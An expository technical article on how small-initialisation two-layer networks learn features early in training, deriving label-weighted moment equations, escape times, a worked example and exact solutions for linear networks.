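# Early feature learning in two-layer networks: how small-time expansions of gradient flow show which features are learned first

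## Two-layer networks, gradient flow and feature directions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. During training, the network usually comes to respond strongly to some patterns in the input and hardly at all to others, which researchers call feature learning. Nobody has a full theory of feature learning for large networks, but researchers can work out much of it by hand for a network with one hidden layer that starts from small random weights. The output of such a network stays close to zero for a while, and during that time simple averages over the data and labels determine which patterns the hidden units pick up, and in what order. Researchers can derive this with a small-time expansion, a Taylor series in the time t since training began.

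### The model and its training equations

A two-layer network takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns the number

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron, with a vector of input weights w_i, an output weight a_i, and an activation function σ that all neurons share, such as tanh or the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). If σ(z) = z, the network is linear. The network is called two-layer because it has two layers of weights, with one hidden layer of neurons between them. A neuron depends on x only through the product w_i·x, so it responds identically to two inputs whose difference is orthogonal to w_i. The direction of w_i determines what the neuron responds to in the input, and the length of w_i and the value of a_i determine how strongly it responds.

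The squared loss L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²] measures the misfit between output and label, where E stands for the average over the data. Gradient descent lowers L by moving every weight a small step downhill, and in the limit of infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow, a differential equation in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. Write r(x) = y(x) − f(x) for the residual, the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. The chain rule then gives two equations for each neuron, with a dot for the rate of change in time:

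ẇ_i = a_i E[r σ'(w_i·x) x]

ȧ_i = E[r σ(w_i·x)]

These equations are exact. In the equation for w_i, each example pulls the weight vector along its input x. The residual sets the strength and sign of the pull, so an example that the network already fits has no effect. For a ReLU, the factor σ' is 1 on inputs where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere, so only those inputs contribute to the average. The output weight a_i scales the motion and reverses it when negative, because a neuron with negative a_i lowers the output when it becomes more active. In the equation for a_i, the output weight rises when the neuron's activity correlates positively with the residual and falls when the correlation is negative.

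For ReLU and linear activations, σ(z) = zσ'(z). Substituting this into the two equations shows that a_i² and |w_i|² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant throughout training, a property called balancedness. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use it to show that if |a_i| ≥ |w_i| at initialization, a_i never changes sign.

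A feature direction is a direction in input space along which hidden weights w_i grow or align during training. For example, take a linear network, inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and the label y = 2x₁. While f is still close to zero, the average in the first equation is approximately E[yx] = (2, 0, …, 0). The hidden weights therefore move only along the first axis, which is the feature direction. The sign of each neuron's output weight determines which way its hidden weights move along that axis.

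### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Whether hidden weights change direction during training depends largely on the initialisation scale α, the typical size of the weights at the start. In a ReLU network of fixed width, the sensitivity of the output to any one weight is initially also of order α, so changing the output by a fixed amount requires a movement of about 1/α, or 1/α² relative to the weights' initial size. For large α this relative movement is very small, and the network can fit its labels while the hidden weights keep nearly the same random directions. For small α the weights must grow many times over before the network can fit the labels, and the data determine the direction of that growth.

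Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the large-scale behaviour lazy training. Every network initially stays close to its linearisation, the first-order Taylor approximation in the weights around the starting point, and training is lazy if the network remains close until training stops. They also showed that multiplying the output by a large constant makes nearly any model lazy if its initial output is close to zero. For a two-layer ReLU network, scaling all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ², so large initial weights have the same effect as a large output multiplier.

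Changing the network's width m can also change how far each neuron moves during training, even when this isn't intended. With a factor 1/√m in front of the sum over neurons, the usual choice for keeping the initial output at a moderate size, shifting every neuron's contribution by δ in a useful direction changes the output by √m·δ. A δ of about 1/√m is therefore enough, and each neuron moves less as the network widens. With a factor 1/m, the output changes by only δ, so every neuron has to move by a fixed amount regardless of width. (Boursier and Flammarion have no factor in front but give each weight a size proportional to 1/√m, which for ReLU is equivalent to a factor 1/m.) However, the factor 1/m also makes the initial output shrink to zero as the width grows. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a one-parameter scale of "richness" for wide networks and finds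 that small initial outputs are necessary for the hidden representation to change appreciably.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast in two dimensions by reproducing an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a ReLU network with 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weight vectors grow a great deal and cluster in angle around the teacher's three directions, but with a multiplier of 30 they hardly move, even though the loss drops.

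Why the lazy regime cannot show which features a network learns becomes clear from the equation for the output. Combining the two training equations gives

df(x)/dt = E_x'[K(x, x') r(x')], where K(x, x') = Σ_i [σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x') + a_i² σ'(w_i·x) σ'(w_i·x') x·x'].

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a correction at x' carries over to x. It depends on the weights. In the lazy regime the weights barely move, so K stays at its random initial value and training reduces to a classical kernel method with a fixed similarity measure that the labels do not influence. Some parts of the target are still learned faster than others, but that order reflects the architecture and the inputs. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to define feature learning, but that every definition requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change. In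 the infinitely wide lazy limit, these activations do not change.

*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) exactly solves the training dynamics of a two-layer linear network on data that lie along one line. The square of the network's learning speed is the sum of two terms. One contains the correlation between input and label, and the other contains only the inputs and the initial weights. With a prefactor of 1/√m, where m is the network's width, the correlation term shrinks as the network widens, but the initialisation term does not. With a prefactor of 1/m, both terms shrink at the same rate, so the target keeps its relative influence on the weights.

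How much feature learning matters in practice is less clear than the theory. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, Chizat and colleagues measured 91.0% test accuracy for a widened ResNet (a standard image network) with ordinary training and 56.7% for its linearised version. Much of that gap comes from poor optimisation, since the linearised network reached only 55.0% on its own training images, while a fixed set of random features, which learns no representation, got 84.2%. The comparison therefore shows that working image networks are far from lazy, but it is a poor estimate of how much feature learning improves accuracy. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) gives a more direct example, using a task in which the network must judge whether two inputs are the same. Networks in the feature-learning regime develop the parallel and antiparallel weights that the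 task requires. Lazy networks cannot, and rely instead on statistical associations that take far more training data, increasingly so as the input dimension grows.

Small initial weights do not guarantee feature learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) points out that a mismatch in size between the two layers can make training lazy even when both are small. The most extreme feature learning also does not give the best results. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained image networks to near-perfect training accuracy at many output scales and found that test accuracy was highest at intermediate scales. For one network on CIFAR-100, it rose from 53.57% at the default scale to 59.76% at a sixteenth of that scale, then fell at still smaller scales. The mathematics is cleanest in the limit of vanishing initial weights, but that does not make it the best setting for training.

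### Targets that depend on a few directions

We can only ask whether a network has found the right directions if the target has such directions. A single-index target depends on the input only through one unit vector u, so that y = g(u·x) for some function g of one variable, called the link function. An example is y = tanh(u·x). A multi-index target depends on a few directions, as in y = (u·x)(v·x), and the space they span is its index space. With a thousand input coordinates, this second target does not depend on 998 of the dimensions, and finding the two that matter is most of the learning problem.

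It is safer to look for the index space than for particular vectors inside it. If u and v are orthogonal, the product (u·x)(v·x) equals half the difference between the squares of p·x and q·x, where p and q are u and v rotated by 45 degrees in their common plane. This target therefore determines the plane but not a particular pair of axes within it.

These models are much older than the interest in neural networks. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) covers decades of statistical work on them, including estimators that closely resemble the earliest stage of training. For standard Gaussian inputs, the label-weighted average of the inputs, E[yx], equals u times the average slope of g, so it directly recovers the hidden direction of the tanh target. For y = (u·x)², this average is zero because the slope of the square is negative on one side of zero and positive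 on the other, and the two cancel. The direction must instead be recovered from the matrix E[y(xxᵀ − I)], whose leading eigenvector is u. The same averages appear in the training equations once f drops out of the residual.

### Why the start is tractable, and why it matters

A network with 1,000 neurons and 100 input coordinates has 101,000 coupled equations. The neurons interact only through the residual r, because the output f depends on all of them. While the output is close to zero, r is close to y, and each neuron follows its own 101 equations independently of the other 999. These equations have the same form for every neuron and only the random starting values differ, so one analysis covers them all. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea past the start of training by observing that neurons that are still small contribute almost nothing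 to the residual, so they keep evolving independently of one another even after a few others have grown large. Setting the output to zero is a valid approximation only while the output is small, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) stresses for ReLU networks.

This short early phase has lasting effects, both good and bad. Boursier and Flammarion prove that ReLU neurons gather on a small number of directions before the loss changes much, so the network behaves as though it had few neurons. They also construct a simple data set on which, as a result of this gathering, the neurons no longer cover all directions and training converges to a point that fails to fit the data, however many neurons the network has and however long it trains. Later stages also depend on earlier ones. For a single-index target, *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and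 Mourrat, 2026) shows that when the network reaches the quadratic part of the link function, a small fraction of neurons grows to fit it while the rest rearrange to preserve the constant and linear parts already learned.

However, feature learning can continue after the network finds its first directions. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, study a network that learns from a teacher network. The first gradient step finds the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. The neurons line up with the individual vectors only near the end of training, and this requires continued training of the hidden layer. In their proof, this training includes a gradually vanishing penalty on large weights.

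### From 1995 to the present

The approach comes from statistical physics. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla trained a student network with fixed output weights on a stream of fresh examples from a teacher network. They replaced the student's thousands of weights with the inner products among student and teacher vectors, which obey a small closed set of differential equations. With three neurons in each network, the student vectors first all settle at equal angles to the three teacher vectors. The error plateaus until tiny initial differences grow and each neuron specialises. Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues with the next landmark, a 2014 solution of deep linear networks, which learn the strongest input–output correlations first. In 2018 Maennel and colleagues described how ReLU neurons align early in training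 when the initial weights are very small. That same year, the tangent kernel drew much of the field towards the lazy regime. Interest in the first steps of training returned around 2022, largely through work on single- and multi-index targets. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Montanari and Wang find that gradient descent first learns directions along which the loss is steep and later learns directions along which it curves downwards. They also compute how many examples per input dimension the later stage takes. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) extends the label-weighted averages to deeper networks, assuming that the layers train one at a time. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the weights of wide linear networks turn towards the right directions in a time that does not depend on the initialisation scale,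 while the loss falls only after a time that grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that scale.

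## How the small-time expansion is derived

While a network's output is close to zero, we can greatly simplify its training equations by replacing the residual r with the label y and the activation function σ with a short Taylor series. This leaves a small system of differential equations for each neuron, which depends on the data only through a few averages.

### From the exact equations to label-weighted moments

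Recall the training equations for one neuron, written here without the index i:

ẇ = a E[r σ'(w·x) x]

ȧ = E[r σ(w·x)]

If every weight has size about α, each neuron contributes about α² to the output f. With α = 0.01 and 100 neurons, f is at most about 0.01, while the labels y have size about one. Replacing the residual r = y − f with y decouples the neurons and introduces an error of about one per cent at the start.

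Now assume σ(0) = 0 and expand the activation function around zero:

σ(z) = c₁z + c₂z²/2 + c₃z³/6 + …, so σ'(z) = c₁ + c₂z + c₃z²/2 + …

Here c_k is the k-th derivative of σ at zero. For tanh, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −2. For the SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), both c₁ and c₂ equal ½. Inserting the series, and using (w·x)x = xxᵀw, gives

ẇ ≈ a (c₁u + c₂Cw + …)

ȧ ≈ c₁ u·w + ½c₂ wᵀCw + …

where u = E[yx] and C = E[yxxᵀ].

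The vector u and the symmetric matrix C are the first two label-weighted moments. The next term in ẇ is ½ac₃ E[y(w·x)²x], which depends on third moments. Each further term has one more factor of w, so it is smaller by a factor of about α, as long as the inputs are moderate in size.

Both equations come from a single function, U(w, a) = a E[yσ(w·x)], which Kunin and colleagues call the utility of a neuron. Its gradient with respect to w is ẇ and its derivative with respect to a is ȧ, so each neuron moves uphill on U. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, use the same quantity for a whole network and call it the neural correlation function. Near the origin, the loss is approximately ½E[y²] minus the sum of the neurons' utilities. If c₁u is not zero, the origin is an ordinary saddle, where the loss curves down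 in some directions and up in others.

### What u and C do to a neuron

Suppose first that C has no effect. Let p be the component of w along u. Then ṗ = c₁|u|a and ȧ = c₁|u|p, so the sum a + p grows like e^(c₁|u|t) and the difference a − p decays at the same rate. The components of w orthogonal to u do not change. For positive c₁, a neuron that starts with a + p > 0 ends up pointing along u with a positive output weight, and one that starts with a + p < 0 ends up pointing along −u with a negative output weight. The product ap is positive in both cases, so both kinds of neuron push the output towards the labels.

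Because u is the same for every neuron, a network with a thousand neurons and one output still learns only one direction from it. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) shows this for a two-layer linear network with correlated inputs by splitting the hidden weights into a part along E[yx], which grows, and a part that has no initial drive and stays at the scale of the initialisation. With several outputs, the linear term can supply more directions because u becomes a matrix with one row per output. Dandi and colleagues show in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that the singular vectors of this matrix provide at most as many directions as there are outputs.

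The matrix C works differently, because it acts on whatever w already contains. Hold a fixed and ignore u. The equation ẇ = ac₂Cw then has the solution

w(t) = exp(ac₂tC) w(0).

Along an eigenvector v of C with eigenvalue λ, the weight grows by a factor of exp(ac₂λt). If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1, then when ac₂t = 3 the first component has grown about 400-fold and the second only 20-fold. The eigenvalue equals E[y(v·x)²], so it measures how strongly the label correlates with the squared projection of the input onto v.

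For c₂ > 0, a neuron with positive output weight a amplifies eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and shrinks those with negative ones, and a neuron with negative a does the reverse. Random initial output weights have both signs, so the network picks out the eigenvectors with the largest |λ|. In a talk on *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi describes this as many power iterations in parallel. Power iteration, the standard way to find a leading eigenvector, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix. Here, all neurons share the matrix C but start from different random vectors.

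How informative C is depends on the mean of the labels and on the activation function. Adding a constant b to every label adds b·E[xxᵀ] to C. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, this term is b times the identity, which amplifies all directions equally and outweighs the informative part of C if b is large. Centring the labels removes this term. For odd activation functions such as tanh, c₂ = 0, so C drops out of the expansion. This reflects a real limit of the network, because a tanh network without bias terms computes an odd function of x and cannot fit an even target such as x₂² − 1.

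### Two meanings of "small time"

Researchers use the phrase "small-time expansion" for two approximations that hold over very different ranges. One is a Taylor polynomial in t. The other is the linearised early flow, meaning the equations above with r replaced by y and only the lowest powers of the weights kept. (The name is slightly loose, since the equations stop being linear once C is included and a moves.)

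For a neuron that starts with C = 0, c₁|u| = ½ and a = p = α, the linearised early flow gives a(t) = αe^(t/2). The growth time, which is the time a takes to grow by a factor of e, is therefore 2. The first-order Taylor polynomial is α(1 + t/2), which is 3% too low at t = 0.5 and 26% too low at t = 2. By t = 9.2 the solution has grown a hundredfold, but the polynomial has grown less than sixfold. The Taylor polynomial must have degree ten to come within 1% of the solution at that time.

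*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) contains a strict small-time expansion for a fixed matrix F of hidden features, a matrix Y of labels, and output weights that start near zero. After a brief time t, the output weights are roughly proportional to tFᵀY. The gradient sent back to the hidden layer is the residual, which is still close to Y, times the transpose of these weights, so its leading term is proportional to YYᵀF. Such an expansion correctly gives the labels' first effect on the hidden weights, but it cannot describe how a direction then grows by a factor of a hundred.

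For that one needs the linearised early flow, which puts no limit on t itself. It fails when the output reaches order one, and that happens later the smaller α is. Shrinking the initial weights therefore lengthens the range of the linearised early flow but does nothing for a Taylor polynomial of fixed degree. (Whether the full Taylor series converges is a separate question, for the section on the power series of the loss.)

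### Turning, growth and escape times

How long does a neuron take to matter? Collect its parameters in one vector θ = (w, a), with length |θ| and direction θ̄ = θ/|θ|. Let κ be the order of the lowest nonzero term of U in these parameters. If c₁u ≠ 0, the leading term is c₁a u·w, which has two factors, so κ = 2. If c₁u = 0 but c₂C ≠ 0, the leading term is ½c₂a wᵀCw and κ = 3. Keeping only that term, Kunin and colleagues split the motion of a neuron into turning and growing:

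dθ̄/dt = |θ|^(κ−2) × (the part of ∇U(θ̄) perpendicular to θ̄)

d|θ|/dt = κ |θ|^(κ−1) U(θ̄)

The second line has an extra factor of |θ|, which is tiny at first, so a neuron of length 0.01 can turn through a large angle while its length changes by only about 0.01.

This separation depends on how small α is. Relative to its own length, a neuron grows at about the same pace as it turns. It grows only moderately while turning into place, perhaps by a factor of ten, but it must grow by a factor of about 1/α to affect the loss. If α is small enough, the neuron settles near a direction where U(θ̄) has a local maximum U* long before it grows large. If α is only moderately small, the neuron may grow large before it has finished turning.

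Once the direction has settled, the growth equation has one unknown and a simple solution. For κ = 2 the length grows exponentially, |θ| = αe^(2U*t), and reaches one at

t = log(1/α) / (2U*).

For κ > 2, integrating |θ|^(1−κ) d|θ| = κU* dt from α to one gives

t = (α^(2−κ) − 1) / (κ(κ − 2)U*).

These are the escape times, up to the choice of how large a change in the loss counts as noticeable. Their dependence on α differs sharply between the cases, as the following values for κU* = 1 show.

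| Order κ | Lowest label-weighted moment involved | Escape time, α = 0.01 | Escape time, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | u = E[yx] | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | C = E[yxxᵀ] | 99 | 9,999 |
| 4 | third moments | about 5,000 | about 50 million |

Several groups have proved versions of these formulas. Kumar and Haupt study networks whose output is multiplied by s^L when all weights are multiplied by s, so L corresponds to κ. They prove that weights of initial scale δ remain of order δ up to a time of order 1/δ^(L−2), and that by then their direction is as close as desired to its limit. For L = 2, if that limit is a sufficiently sharp maximum of the neural correlation function, the network leaves the origin after a time equal to log(1/δ) divided by twice the function's value at that maximum, plus a bounded amount. This matches the κ = 2 formula. Their proofs require continuous gradients, so they don't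 cover the ReLU.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, cover smooth activations such as tanh, for which scaling the weights does not simply scale the output. The difference a² − |w|² is then no longer constant, but it drifts at a rate proportional to zσ'(z) − σ(z), whose series starts at second order or higher. Near the origin this drift is small enough to keep the two layers growing together. With Γ = |E[yx]| > 0 and r layers that start at a small scale ε, they prove that the escape time is of order

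- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

A two-layer network has r = 2 if the weights in both layers start small. If only the hidden weights start small, r = 1 and the delay no longer depends on ε, because output weights of order one make the hidden weights change at full speed from the start. A two-layer network therefore has a long plateau only if both layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese set one constant for each r from 1 to 6 using their experiments at the smallest ε, then closely predicted the escape times measured at the other scales.

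The order κ also changes how neurons compete. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, illustrate the κ = 3 case with the equation v̇ = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two neurons start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has only reached 0.08 when the first reaches one, at t = 99. Under exponential growth, the second would stay at 90% of the first. So for κ = 3, small differences in the starting values determine which neuron escapes. A wider network is more likely to contain a neuron with a large starting value, so its plateaus should be shorter. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adding units shortened the plateaus of a linear self-attention model, which is quadratic in each unit's input weights, but had little effect on a linear network.

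For a general activation function, Zhang and colleagues state that the lowest nonvanishing Taylor term governs the early dynamics, provided the corresponding data average is not zero. In *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) call the order of the activation's first nonzero derivative at zero its multiplicity, which is 1 for tanh and 2 for z·tanh(z). κ is at least one more than the multiplicity, and it is higher if the corresponding data average is zero.

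### A worked example

Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians and let the target be

y = 0.5x₁ + (x₂² − 1).

Take c₁ = c₂ = 1 and α = 0.01. The scaled SiLU 2z/(1 + e^(−z)), one of the activations Chen and colleagues consider, has these coefficients and a cubic coefficient of zero.

The moments follow from those of a Gaussian. Since E[x₁²] = 1 and odd moments vanish, u = (0.5, 0, …, 0). The entry of C at position (2, 2) is E[(x₂² − 1)x₂²] = 3 − 1 = 2, and every other entry is zero. The linearised early flow for one neuron is therefore

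ẇ₁ = 0.5a

ẇ₂ = 2aw₂

ȧ = 0.5w₁ + w₂²

and all other coordinates of w stay where they started.

In the linear direction, a and w₁ both start at 0.01, grow as 0.01e^(t/2), and reach one at t = 2 log 100 ≈ 9.2.

Without the 0.5x₁ term, the target has only its quadratic part, and growth is fastest when w₂ = √2·a, which gives ȧ = 2a². Starting from a = 0.01, the solution is a(t) = 0.01/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches one at t = 49.5 and becomes infinite at t = 50. The infinity comes from the approximation; in the real network the residual shrinks and stops the growth. If w₂ and a both start at 0.01, which is a less favourable ratio, these times rise to about 62.

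The linear part has variance 0.25 and the quadratic part has variance 2, so the quadratic part accounts for 89% of the target's variance. The network still learns x₁ first, by a wide margin. The degree of each part decides the order here, because it determines whether growth is exponential from the start or stays slow until a becomes large. The result also depends on α, since the escape time is 2 log(1/α) for the linear part and (1/α − 1)/2 for the quadratic part. At α = 0.1 these are nearly equal, about 4.6 and 4.5. The linear direction has a clear lead only for smaller initial weights, and the lead widens quickly as α decreases.

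The figure of 50 is too pessimistic for the full target, however, because the two parts share the output weight a. The equation for w₂ has the growth rate 2a, and the linear part makes a grow exponentially. Putting a = 0.01e^(t/2) into it gives

w₂(t) = w₂(0) exp(4(a(t) − 0.01)).

By t = 6, a has risen to 0.20 and w₂ has more than doubled. Without the linear part, w₂ would have grown by only 13%. A single neuron has fitted about 8% of the linear part by then, so the approximation is still reasonable.

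In a wider network, most of the speed-up comes later. Suppose 100 neurons start with |a| = |w₁| = |w₂| = 0.01. In each neuron a and w₁ have the same sign, positive in half the neurons and negative in the other half, while the sign of w₂ is random. The network fits the linear part at roughly t = 4, when each product aw₁ reaches 0.005 and |a| is therefore about 0.07. The pull from u then disappears, but the output weights keep their new size. In the neurons with positive a, w₂ now grows at a rate of about 0.14, up from 0.02 at the start. If we carry the same equations forward and neglect smaller interactions between the neurons, the network fits the quadratic part a little after t = 20, compared with about t = 60 if the linear part were absent. In the neurons with negative a, w₂ shrinks, so only half of the network learns the second direction.

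### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumed that σ(0) = 0, but the logistic sigmoid has σ(0) = ½. To leading order, the output weights then follow ȧ = ½E[y], which doesn't depend on any input direction. If the labels have nonzero mean, the output weights all move together at a constant speed until the network predicts the average label. The origin is then no longer a saddle point, there is no delay that grows as α shrinks, and the output weights are no longer small and random by the time input directions affect training. The formulas above apply to such a network only if the labels are centred or the activation is shifted.

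Smoothness at zero matters because c₁ and c₂ are derivatives there. The ReLU has no single slope at zero, and making w smaller does not change which inputs activate the neuron. The average that drives a ReLU neuron therefore depends on the direction of w however small w is, so the section on ReLU networks covers this case separately.

The output has to be small as well, and this is a condition on the network as a whole. Keeping the leading part of f in the residual replaces u by

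u − c₁ΣW, where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and W is the sum of a_j w_j over all neurons.

The common pull therefore fades as the network fits the linear part of the target, and it fades faster along input directions with high variance. For a single feature with its output weight fixed at one, Dandi and colleagues derive −c₁²Σw as the corresponding first correction to ẇ. Many small neurons can together produce a large output, so a wide network leaves the early phase before its individual neurons reach size one. Common initialisation schemes do not satisfy the small-output condition even at the start. In LeCun's scheme, as listed by Chen and colleagues, output weights have size 1/√m and input weights have size 1/√d, where m is the width and d the input dimension. If the input coordinates have unit variance, the output is then of order one from the first step. Experiments therefore need smaller initial weights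 to show the dynamics described in this section.

The Taylor series also requires w·x to be small, which small entries of w do not guarantee when the input is high-dimensional. With 10,000 coordinates of unit variance and weights of 0.01 each, w·x has a typical size of one. In Rawal and DeWeese's error bounds for activations like tanh, the dimension enters only through the requirement that the weight scale times the square root of the total input variance be small.

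A similar expansion may hold even when w·x is of order one. Dandi and colleagues replace the Taylor series of σ' with an expansion in polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another on the data. The first two terms again contain u and C, with different coefficients. They argue by counting dimensions that higher-degree terms would largely average out of the gradient. If the data have D effective degrees of freedom, there are about D^k independent polynomials of degree k, and a randomly initialised neuron has a squared overlap of only about D^(−k) with any given one. This argument is heuristic, but they do measure such a decay with k on CIFAR-10 images.

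The formulas use exact averages, but real training averages over n examples. Chen and colleagues, like Rawal and DeWeese, assume that u is not zero. For the purely quadratic target x₂² − 1, the exact u is zero, but its estimate from a sample is not. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, sampling noise gives the estimate a length of about 0.14. At that rate, a spurious linear direction grows a hundredfold by about t = 32, well before the true quadratic direction would escape on its own at t = 50. The same sample size would cause little trouble in the worked example, where u has length 0.5. Slow directions therefore need more data as well as more time, because sampling noise in a lower moment can make a spurious direction grow first.

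### The layerwise statement for deeper networks

Nothing in the derivation required x to be the raw input. In a deep network, the input of layer ℓ is the output z of the layer before it, and the later layers together act as the output weight. Dandi and colleagues turn this observation into a general statement, Proposition 1 of *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. They train the layers one after another by gradient descent with step size η, and assume that each later layer starts at a scale vanishingly small compared with the one before it. A neuron with weight vector w in layer ℓ then satisfies, for a short time,

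w(t+1) − w(t) ≈ η p û + η q Ĉw(t) + O(|w(0)|²),

where t now counts steps, and û and Ĉ are the averages of yz and yzzᵀ over the training examples. The numbers p and q differ from neuron to neuron. They equal σ'(0) and σ''(0) times an effective output weight, the product of the initial weights along the paths from that neuron to the output. In a two-layer network the effective output weight is simply a, and the formula reduces to the equation for ẇ derived above, with a held fixed.

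The formal theorem requires σ(0) = 0 and three bounded derivatives, and it excludes neurons whose effective output weight cancels. It covers about τα/η steps, where α is the initial scale of the layer and τ is a constant. During these steps, the weights stay within a constant multiple of α. The term with û contributes at most order α in total, the term with Ĉ at most order α², and the neglected terms add up to at most order α³.

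Dandi and colleagues derive the approximation w(t) ≈ exp(qĈt)w(0) from the proposition, with the step size absorbed into t, and interpret early training as a filter that keeps the eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest |λ|. This interpretation goes further than the proposition, which establishes only the direction of the first small movement. Over τα/η steps, the Ĉ term changes the weights by at most a fraction of order α, whereas an eigenvector dominates only after the weights have changed by many times their initial size. They extrapolate that the same movement continues long enough to select features, present this as a hypothesis, and use it as the basis of a layer-by-layer learning algorithm.

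Fixing the output weights also removes the most important effect in the worked example, where the linear part of the target enlarged a and the larger a then sped up learning of the quadratic part. In the layerwise setting, p and q stay constant while a layer trains, so û and Ĉ act simultaneously and û cannot speed up the effect of Ĉ. When both layers of a two-layer network train at once, the coupled equations for w and a predict timing better, even where the proposition gives the correct directions.

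## Linear networks: directions align first, then the strongest grows

If σ(z) = z, the training equations have exact solutions for some starting weights. We can use these solutions to check the linearised early flow and to follow training after that approximation fails. A linear network can only learn a linear map, but its training is still nonlinear in the weights because the output contains products of the two layers' weights.

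Let the network have several outputs, so that the output weights of neuron i form a vector a_i. The network then computes f(x) = Zx, where Z is the sum of the matrices a_i w_iᵀ. Assume for now that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. The exact training equations are then

ẇ_i = (M − Z)ᵀ a_i

ȧ_i = (M − Z) w_i

where the matrix M = E[yxᵀ] replaces the vector u of the single-output case. The data enter only through M. These equations also describe gradient flow for factorising M into two smaller matrices, a problem that comes up again with word embeddings.

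The singular value decomposition splits M into pairs of directions, one in input space and one in output space, each pair with a strength called its singular value. In this section the activation function is the identity, so σ stands for a singular value. A perfectly trained network maps the k-th input direction to the k-th output direction, multiplied by σ_k.

### The exact solution for one direction

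Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for starting weights that already lie along the singular directions, so that the directions do not interact. In the simplest version, each direction has one neuron to itself, with input weights of length b and output weights of length a. Then

ȧ = b(σ − ab)

ḃ = a(σ − ab).

By balancedness, two weights that both start small remain nearly equal. Setting a = b and writing s = ab for the learned strength gives

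ṡ = ȧb + aḃ = (a² + b²)(σ − s) = 2s(σ − s).

This is the logistic equation. If s starts at s₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

s(t) = σe^(2σt) / (e^(2σt) − 1 + σ/s₀).

The network has learned half of the direction at about t = log(σ/s₀)/(2σ), and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/σ. For σ = 1 and s₀ = 10⁻⁴, the halfway point is t = 4.6. Lowering s₀ to 10⁻⁸ delays it to 9.2, but the rise still takes 2.2. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau but not the rise. The network learns stronger directions first because both times are shorter for larger σ.

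The linearised early flow drops s from the bracket and gives s₀e^(2σt). This estimate is 11% too high when the network has learned 10% of the direction. The linearised solution reaches σ when the exact solution reaches σ/2, so the escape time from the linearised flow is when the network has learned half of the direction.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the curve on networks that started from small random weights. The data were 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each, generated by a simulated branching tree. The curve described both linear and tanh networks reasonably well, with some delay in each case. They warn that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the task.

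### Silent alignment

The formula works for random initial weights, even though they do not start along the singular directions, because they align with those directions while they are still tiny. Dropping Z gives the early equations ẇ_i = Mᵀa_i and ȧ_i = Mw_i, under which the components of the weights along the k-th direction grow like e^(σ_k t).

With singular values 2 and 0.5, a neuron's component along the stronger direction has grown by t = 3 by a factor about 90 times larger than its component along the weaker one. If the learned strength started at 10⁻⁸, it has only reached about 0.0016 in the stronger direction, less than 0.1% of its final value. The leading direction has therefore almost settled before the loss has changed much.

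Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this "silent alignment". For a single output, they found that the hidden weights align within a time of about 1/σ, however small the initial weights are. The loss falls only after a time of order log(σ/α²)/σ.

In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, the tangent kernel becomes proportional to xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′ during alignment, where β is the unit vector along the target direction. The kernel is then twice as large along β as along any perpendicular direction, and afterward only its overall size changes. Because the kernel keeps its shape while the loss falls, the trained network computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with the final kernel, and the difference vanishes as the initial weights shrink. So a network can learn features and still be equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel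 depends on the labels.

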